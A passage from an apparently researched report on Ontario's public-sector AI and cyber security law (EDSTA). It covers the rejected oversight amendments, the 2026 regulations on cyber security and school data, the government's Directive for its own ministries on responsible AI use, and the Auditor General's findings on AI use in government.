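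Her proposed remedy was a surprisingly mild clause stating that the IPC "shall have all the powers, duties, and functions currently established by" Ontario's privacy laws in relation to the bodies the EDSTA covers. The NDP moved it as amendment 1, adding "for greater certainty" at the beginning.

The government members treated oversight by the commissioner as a transfer of power. Will Bouma suggested that the commissioner resign, win a seat and become the minister if she wanted to oversee the legislation. Kristyn Wong-Tam of the NDP called this absurd, since the commissioner's independence is meant to protect the public. Bouma then said he was happy for commissioners to investigate and report, but that "powers, duties and functions" belonged with elected members. Riddell said the commissioner's office already had oversight under Schedule 1. Kosseim, the commissioner, had told the committee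 a week earlier that Schedule 1 did not mention her office.

Glover said that the commissioner was asking only for the powers she already had, and the wording supports him. Drafters use "for greater certainty" to confirm what the law already provides, and "currently established" limits the clause to existing powers. With or without the clause, the IPC could investigate whether a hospital had misused patients' information in an AI system, if health privacy law gave it that power. The clause would not clearly have let the commissioner order the hospital to adopt an accountability framework or test its system for bias, because no existing privacy law imposes those duties.

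Glover made this somewhat less clear by saying that the IPC's powers should apply to "the implementation of this bill", which sounds like a wider role. On the more natural reading, the government rejected a clause that would have required it to give up very little and would not have ended the self-governing model. Amendment 4 would have come closer to ending that model because it called for independent reviews of whether public bodies were complying with the Act. Amendment 1 was defeated, and the vote was not recorded because Glover asked for a recorded vote too late.

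Kosseim also wanted to protect employees who report violations. Schedule 2 protects only whistleblowers who report breaches of FIPPA, so a school board employee who revealed that the board was breaking an AI regulation would not be covered. Amendment 16 would have let anyone with reasonable grounds report a breach of the EDSTA in confidence to the IPC or an officer chosen by the minister, with fines of up to $5,000 for retaliation. Riddell said that laws such as the Public Service of Ontario Act already provided robust protection, but that Act deals with the province's own public service, not with employees of cities or school boards. The amendment lost six to one.

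The commissioner also made fairly conventional requests about consultation. She asked for a public comment period, modelled on the one in Ontario's health privacy law, before the government made any regulation. She also asked for a duty to consult her office on regulations and directives that affected privacy or access to information. One reason was the risk of conflicting rules. Scassa had warned that regulations on children's data could set lower standards than FIPPA or MFIPPA, creating a "confusing and misleading system". Under section 14, FIPPA or MFIPPA would prevail, but a school board would first have to notice the conflict.

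McCarthy promised that the IPC would be "very much involved" in developing the regulations, though his promise would not bind a future minister. His government had some credibility on this because Kosseim said it had consulted her office extensively on the bill, in an open and collaborative way. But she also said officials had explained only some of their reasons for not adopting her recommendations.

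The duty to consult on regulations was part of amendment 4, which failed. The committee also rejected two amendments requiring the minister to consult the IPC before issuing directives. Riddell said consultation could cause delays during a cyber attack. That concern is reasonable for urgent cyber security directives, but an exception for emergencies would have addressed it.

AMCTO wanted municipalities to help develop the rules as well. Arbuckle said more than 60 per cent of them had fewer than 10,000 people, and some had as few as five staff. He asked for minimum standards that small towns could meet and clearer guidance on using AI appropriately. The ministry had told his association that municipalities were not the specific target of the legislation, but he expected the rules to affect them anyway.

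Kosseim ended her opening statement to the committee with "Let's not miss this opportunity". After the bill received royal assent, she said it had "missed the opportunity" to secure Ontarians' trust.

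## Which rules apply to AI in Ontario's public sector now

Cabinet brought the EDSTA into force two months after royal assent. The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025), dated 28 January, set 29 January 2025 as the start date for sections 1 to 16, which include all the AI provisions. Some of Schedule 2's changes to FIPPA took effect the same day, and the rest followed on 1 July 2025.

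When the Act's AI provisions came into force, cabinet and the minister gained powers they could use whenever they chose. Hospitals and cities still had nothing to comply with by September 2026, because no regulation had named any body under sections 5, 6 or 8. The cyber security part of the Act also depended on regulations. Section 2 came into force in January 2025 but required nothing of universities until a regulation took effect 17 months later, on 1 July 2026.

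### The first two regulations

The government filed its first two regulations under the Act on 23 March 2026, one on cyber security and one on children's data. The Government of Ontario's *Digital Ontario* page had invited comments on both subjects through the public registry. Kosseim said her office would examine the drafts closely and make recommendations, according to Law Times' *IPC says it expects steady government progress in implementing recommendations*. The Act did not require this consultation, but the government kept McCarthy's promise to the committee in this case.

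The cyber security regulation, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 51/26* (2026), applies to universities, colleges, school boards, children's aid societies and most public hospitals. It does not apply to municipalities or library boards, so Hamilton and the Toronto Public Library have no duties under it, even though McCarthy had cited the attacks on them as reasons for the bill.

Each body the regulation covers must choose a senior manager with authority over cyber security as its contact for the ministry, and a second employee as an alternate. The body must assess the maturity of its cyber security by 1 July 2027 and at least every two years after that, and send the ministry a summary with an overall score. The regulation sets no minimum score. The body must also report a critical incident within 72 hours of confirming it. An incident is critical if, for example, it seriously disrupts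 services or puts public safety at risk.

The reports go to the ministry's chief information security officer. The law firm BLG wrote in *Ontario introduces cyber and educational technology regulations* (2026) that, in receiving them, the province would act as a funder of security and possibly a coordinator between institutions, not as an enforcer.

The Government of Ontario's children's data regulation, *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026), applies only to school boards. A board must give written notice when it will disclose a pupil's personal information to the company that owns a software application, if the board uses the software for its legal duties or acquired it for pupils. The notice must list the specific information, the purpose, the legal authority, the application and its owner, and must explain what people can do if they think someone has misused the data. The board must give the notice to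 parents, or to pupils who are 16 or older, as early in the school year as is feasible.

The regulation covers free software as well as paid, so it would apply to an AI tutor that received pupils' personal information. But the board does not have to say that the product uses AI, and the regulation gives parents no right to refuse. The regulation may help AI oversight mainly by prompting boards to list their software. BLG advised boards that they would need a complete inventory by September 2026, and a board that compiles one will probably find AI tools it did not know about.

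Both regulations are much narrower than the Act allows. The law firm Hicks Morley noted in *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) that the government could have included children's aid societies in the regulation on children's data. The government chose duties that an organisation can meet with documents and notices, and it set up no independent check on compliance. A similar AI regulation might require universities and hospitals to report their AI systems to the ministry without setting standards for accuracy or fairness, but two regulations are weak evidence of what a third would contain.

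### Still no AI regulation

Hicks Morley noted in March 2026 that the government had not issued an AI regulation. In July, the Government of Ontario's page on the Act still listed only the other two regulations. In August, the government's *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* promised to continue consulting "as we consider potential requirements for the broader public sector". The word "potential" suggests that the government had not committed to making AI rules for hospitals, schools and cities.

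The latest dated evidence is the 9 September 2026 entry in the OECD's policy database, which still contained the words "if regulations are approved". Any AI regulation filed after that date would have to appear on e-Laws.

Kosseim had asked the government to act more than a year earlier. In *From Vision to Impact*, her June 2025 annual report as Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, she said she was still concerned about "the lack of substantive rules in the statute itself". She described Bill 194 as the start of a conversation about regulation and offered to help shape the rules that followed. Her office's news release, *Information and Privacy Commissioner urges government to close regulatory gaps* (2025), called for "meaningful, enforceable regulations", with binding guardrails and independent oversight for public sector AI.

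Cabinet could set the guardrails by regulation under section 7. Oversight is harder to add because the EDSTA gives the commissioner no role. Giving her new powers to investigate or make orders would probably require an amendment to the Act, not just a regulation.

In April 2026, Parsons, the commissioner's technology director, told a cyber security conference that the EDSTA was "no more than an empty shell", although he also called it a "highly laudable effort" (Urosevic, 2026, *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*). "Empty shell" was accurate for AI but less fair to the Act as a whole, since the government had filed the other two regulations three weeks earlier.

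Urosevic's article included no reply from the government. The OECD entry comes closest to defending the Act's design, describing it as a durable foundation that lets the government refine later requirements as risks and technologies change. McCarthy made much the same argument in 2024, but that argument does not explain why there were still no AI regulations 19 months after the Act came into force.

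### The directive for ministries and agencies

Ministries and provincial agencies must already follow the Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive*, which took effect on 1 December 2024, six days after Bill 194 received royal assent. The Management Board of Cabinet issued it as an internal order under that committee's own statute, so it does not depend on the EDSTA. The committee can change the Directive without a vote in the Assembly and can exempt a ministry or agency in exceptional circumstances. The Directive contains no penalties and gives the IPC no role in enforcing it.

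The Directive applies when a ministry wants to use AI to develop or deliver a policy, program or service, or to make decisions about one. The ministry must first document the problem it wants to solve and decide whether AI is justified. It must then identify the risks, determine how serious they are, apply controls in proportion to them and keep the assessment up to date. This is close to the risk-based approach that Kosseim and IBM had recommended for the Act, though the Directive does not define its risk levels or ban any particular use.

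Ministries must report their AI uses and risks each year to the ministry responsible for the Directive and help it publish a list. The list is online as the Government of Ontario's dataset *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service*. Agencies must publish their own lists, keep records of their risk assessments and report to the ministry that oversees them.

Ministries and agencies have further duties when members of the public deal directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, or when AI is involved in a decision about them, such as whether they qualify for a benefit. The ministry or agency must disclose that it is using AI and give people an accessible way to ask about it. Someone who disagrees with the decision gets no new right to a review and must use whatever appeal already exists.

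One of the Directive's six principles is to provide "meaningful explanations of decisions", but its specific requirements do not include a duty to explain individual results. An applicant might therefore learn that AI played a part in a refusal but not why it counted against them. Kosseim still said she was pleased that the Directive had at least partly adopted her principles. The Directive gives people dealing with a ministry more protection than the EDSTA currently gives anyone.

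### What the Auditor General found

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published on 12 May 2026, examined how well these internal rules worked from January to November 2025, roughly their first year. It found large gaps between the policy and what staff did.

About 12,000 civil servants visited some 400 AI websites between April and August 2025. Microsoft's security software rated 244 of the sites as unsafe or unsecured, and the ministry had not blocked many of them. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only approved chatbot, accounted for about 6 per cent of use, and other popular chatbots made up the rest. Only 1,800 of 55,000 staff had completed the optional course on responsible AI.

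The safety ratings deserve some caution because Microsoft also sells the approved chatbot. The auditors did not report a leak of personal information through these sites, but the ministry could hardly have ruled one out, since it did not monitor whether staff were uploading such information.

The auditors also looked at the Document Verification Service, a facial recognition system that will let people prove their identity online. The vendor had tested it on only 214 people in 2022, and described that group as "too small" in its own report. A 2023 test of whether the system could detect faked faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry had not challenged these limits and, at the time of the audit, had no plan for more representative testing. If the system works less well for some groups, people in them could face more rejections or delays when they try to use government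 services.

The auditors said the Directive requires representative training and testing data. The published text does not explicitly include this requirement, which may come from the playbook that helps ministries apply the Directive. If so, civil servants who read only the Directive could miss an important safeguard.

The audit also found problems in an area the Directive does not cover. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, which turn a conversation between a clinician and a patient into medical notes. It tested the systems on two simulated recordings. Twelve of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine added information that was not in the recordings, such as a referral. Accuracy counted for 4 per cent of a vendor's score, and a vendor could score zero on it and still pass. Having a presence in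 Ontario counted for 30 per cent.

This seems a good case for using the EDSTA, although clinicians are supposed to check these notes and two recordings are a small test. The minister could set a minimum accuracy standard under section 8 for scribes used in hospitals, though probably not for those used by family doctors in private practice.

The auditors also described a September 2024 incident in which an unapproved AI transcription tool recorded patients' information at a hospital meeting and automatically sent notes to current and former staff. The hospital might now have to report such an incident under O. Reg. 51/26 because it affected the confidentiality of digital information. The incident would also have to meet one of the regulation's tests for a critical incident, such as a significant risk to public confidence.

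The ministry accepted all five recommendations addressed to it. It said it had since blocked high-risk AI websites, increased Copilot Chat use to about 23,000 people a month, and begun introducing the identity system in phases, with in-person alternatives and testing on diverse users. The auditors had not verified these claims. They had also criticised the ministry for not identifying any AI uses to prohibit, although the EDSTA allows for such bans. The ministry's response promised better standards and governance but did not mention prohibitions.

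### How privacy law applies to AI

Existing privacy law covers AI systems whenever they use personal information. The written privacy impact assessments that Bill 194 added to FIPPA have been mandatory since 1 July 2025 (Blakes, 2025). A university that buys software to predict which students will drop out would have to prepare one. The assessment may reveal that the university is collecting too much data or has a weak contract, but it does not have to establish whether the predictions are accurate.

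Municipalities and school boards will have a similar duty from 1 January 2027. Hicks Morley's *Ontario Modernizes Its Freedom of Information and Privacy Regime* (2026) reports that Kosseim had urged the government to bring MFIPPA into line with FIPPA, and that the government did so in Bill 97, a budget bill that received royal assent on 24 April 2026. Local bodies will also have to report breaches, and the IPC will be able to review their practices, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill 97 Explained*. These changes close much of the gap that Bill 194 left between provincial and local privacy rules.

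A case from before Bill 194 shows how far privacy law can go. In January 2021, a student complained about Respondus Monitor, the exam software at McMaster University in Hamilton. It recorded students through their webcams and used AI to flag behaviour that might indicate cheating, including where they looked and how they sat. A flag was not proof of cheating. The instructor received a report and could ask the university's academic integrity office for permission to view the recording.

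Three years later, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario published its findings in *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024). The commissioner concluded that the university could use the software to supervise exams and that the information it collected was necessary for that purpose. But the university had broken FIPPA by not giving students adequate notice and by agreeing to a contract that let the vendor use their personal information to improve its system without their consent. The commissioner recommended changes to bring the university into compliance and, because of the heightened risks of AI, additional guardrails.

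McMaster had assessed the software's privacy and security risks before it signed the contract and had published a summary in July 2020. An organisation can complete an assessment and still get the law wrong, so the new duty might not have prevented these breaches. The commissioner's new power to order an institution to change its practices may matter more here. But that power concerns personal information, so a student whose only complaint was that the software flagged innocent behaviour too often would have a weaker case under FIPPA.

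### The regulators' joint principles

In January 2026, the Ontario Human Rights Commission and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario issued joint principles for organisations that use AI. According to Global News' *Ontario watchdogs release strategy for 'responsible' use of artificial intelligence*, Kosseim said the two offices felt it was urgent to remind institutions of their existing obligations. She hoped the government would adopt binding regulations "sooner rather than later". Scassa thought the principles filled a gap left by the province's delay.

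The principles largely repeat the six that Kosseim had wanted in the Act, but they give public bodies more practical detail. An organisation should reassess a system's safety if it puts the system to a new use. Depending on the risk, it should let people opt out of an automated decision or have it reviewed. Someone should have the authority to pause the system or shut it down. Section 6 of the EDSTA does not require the human overseer to have this authority.

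These principles are recommendations and create no new legal duties. But the law firm Lerners explained in *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026) that the two regulators intend to use them when they assess how organisations adopt AI. A university that ignored them might therefore find it harder to defend itself against a student's privacy complaint. The Ontario Human Rights Commission has also compared the principles with the Directive to help ministries apply the two together.

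### Who has to follow what

The table shows which rules apply to four common kinds of public body. It is based on the latest known position, from September 2026, when there was no AI regulation.

| Rule | Ministry | University | School board | Municipality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDSTA duties on AI (ss. 5, 6 and 8) | None yet | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| Cyber security regulation (O. Reg. 51/26) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
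| Notice about pupils' data (O. Reg. 52/26) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Responsible Use of AI Directive | Yes | No | No | No |
| General privacy law | FIPPA | FIPPA | MFIPPA | MFIPPA |
| Mandatory privacy impact assessment | Since July 2025 | Since July 2025 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Joint principles of January 2026 | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance |

The Human Rights Code also applies to all four. A ministry that uses AI to help decide who gets a benefit must assess the risks and tell applicants about its use of AI, but a city that uses the same system for a similar benefit has no equivalent duty under the EDSTA or the Directive.

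Some local bodies are writing their own rules in the meantime. The Hamilton Police Services Board's AI policy, for example, cites both the joint principles and the Directive, although neither binds the board.
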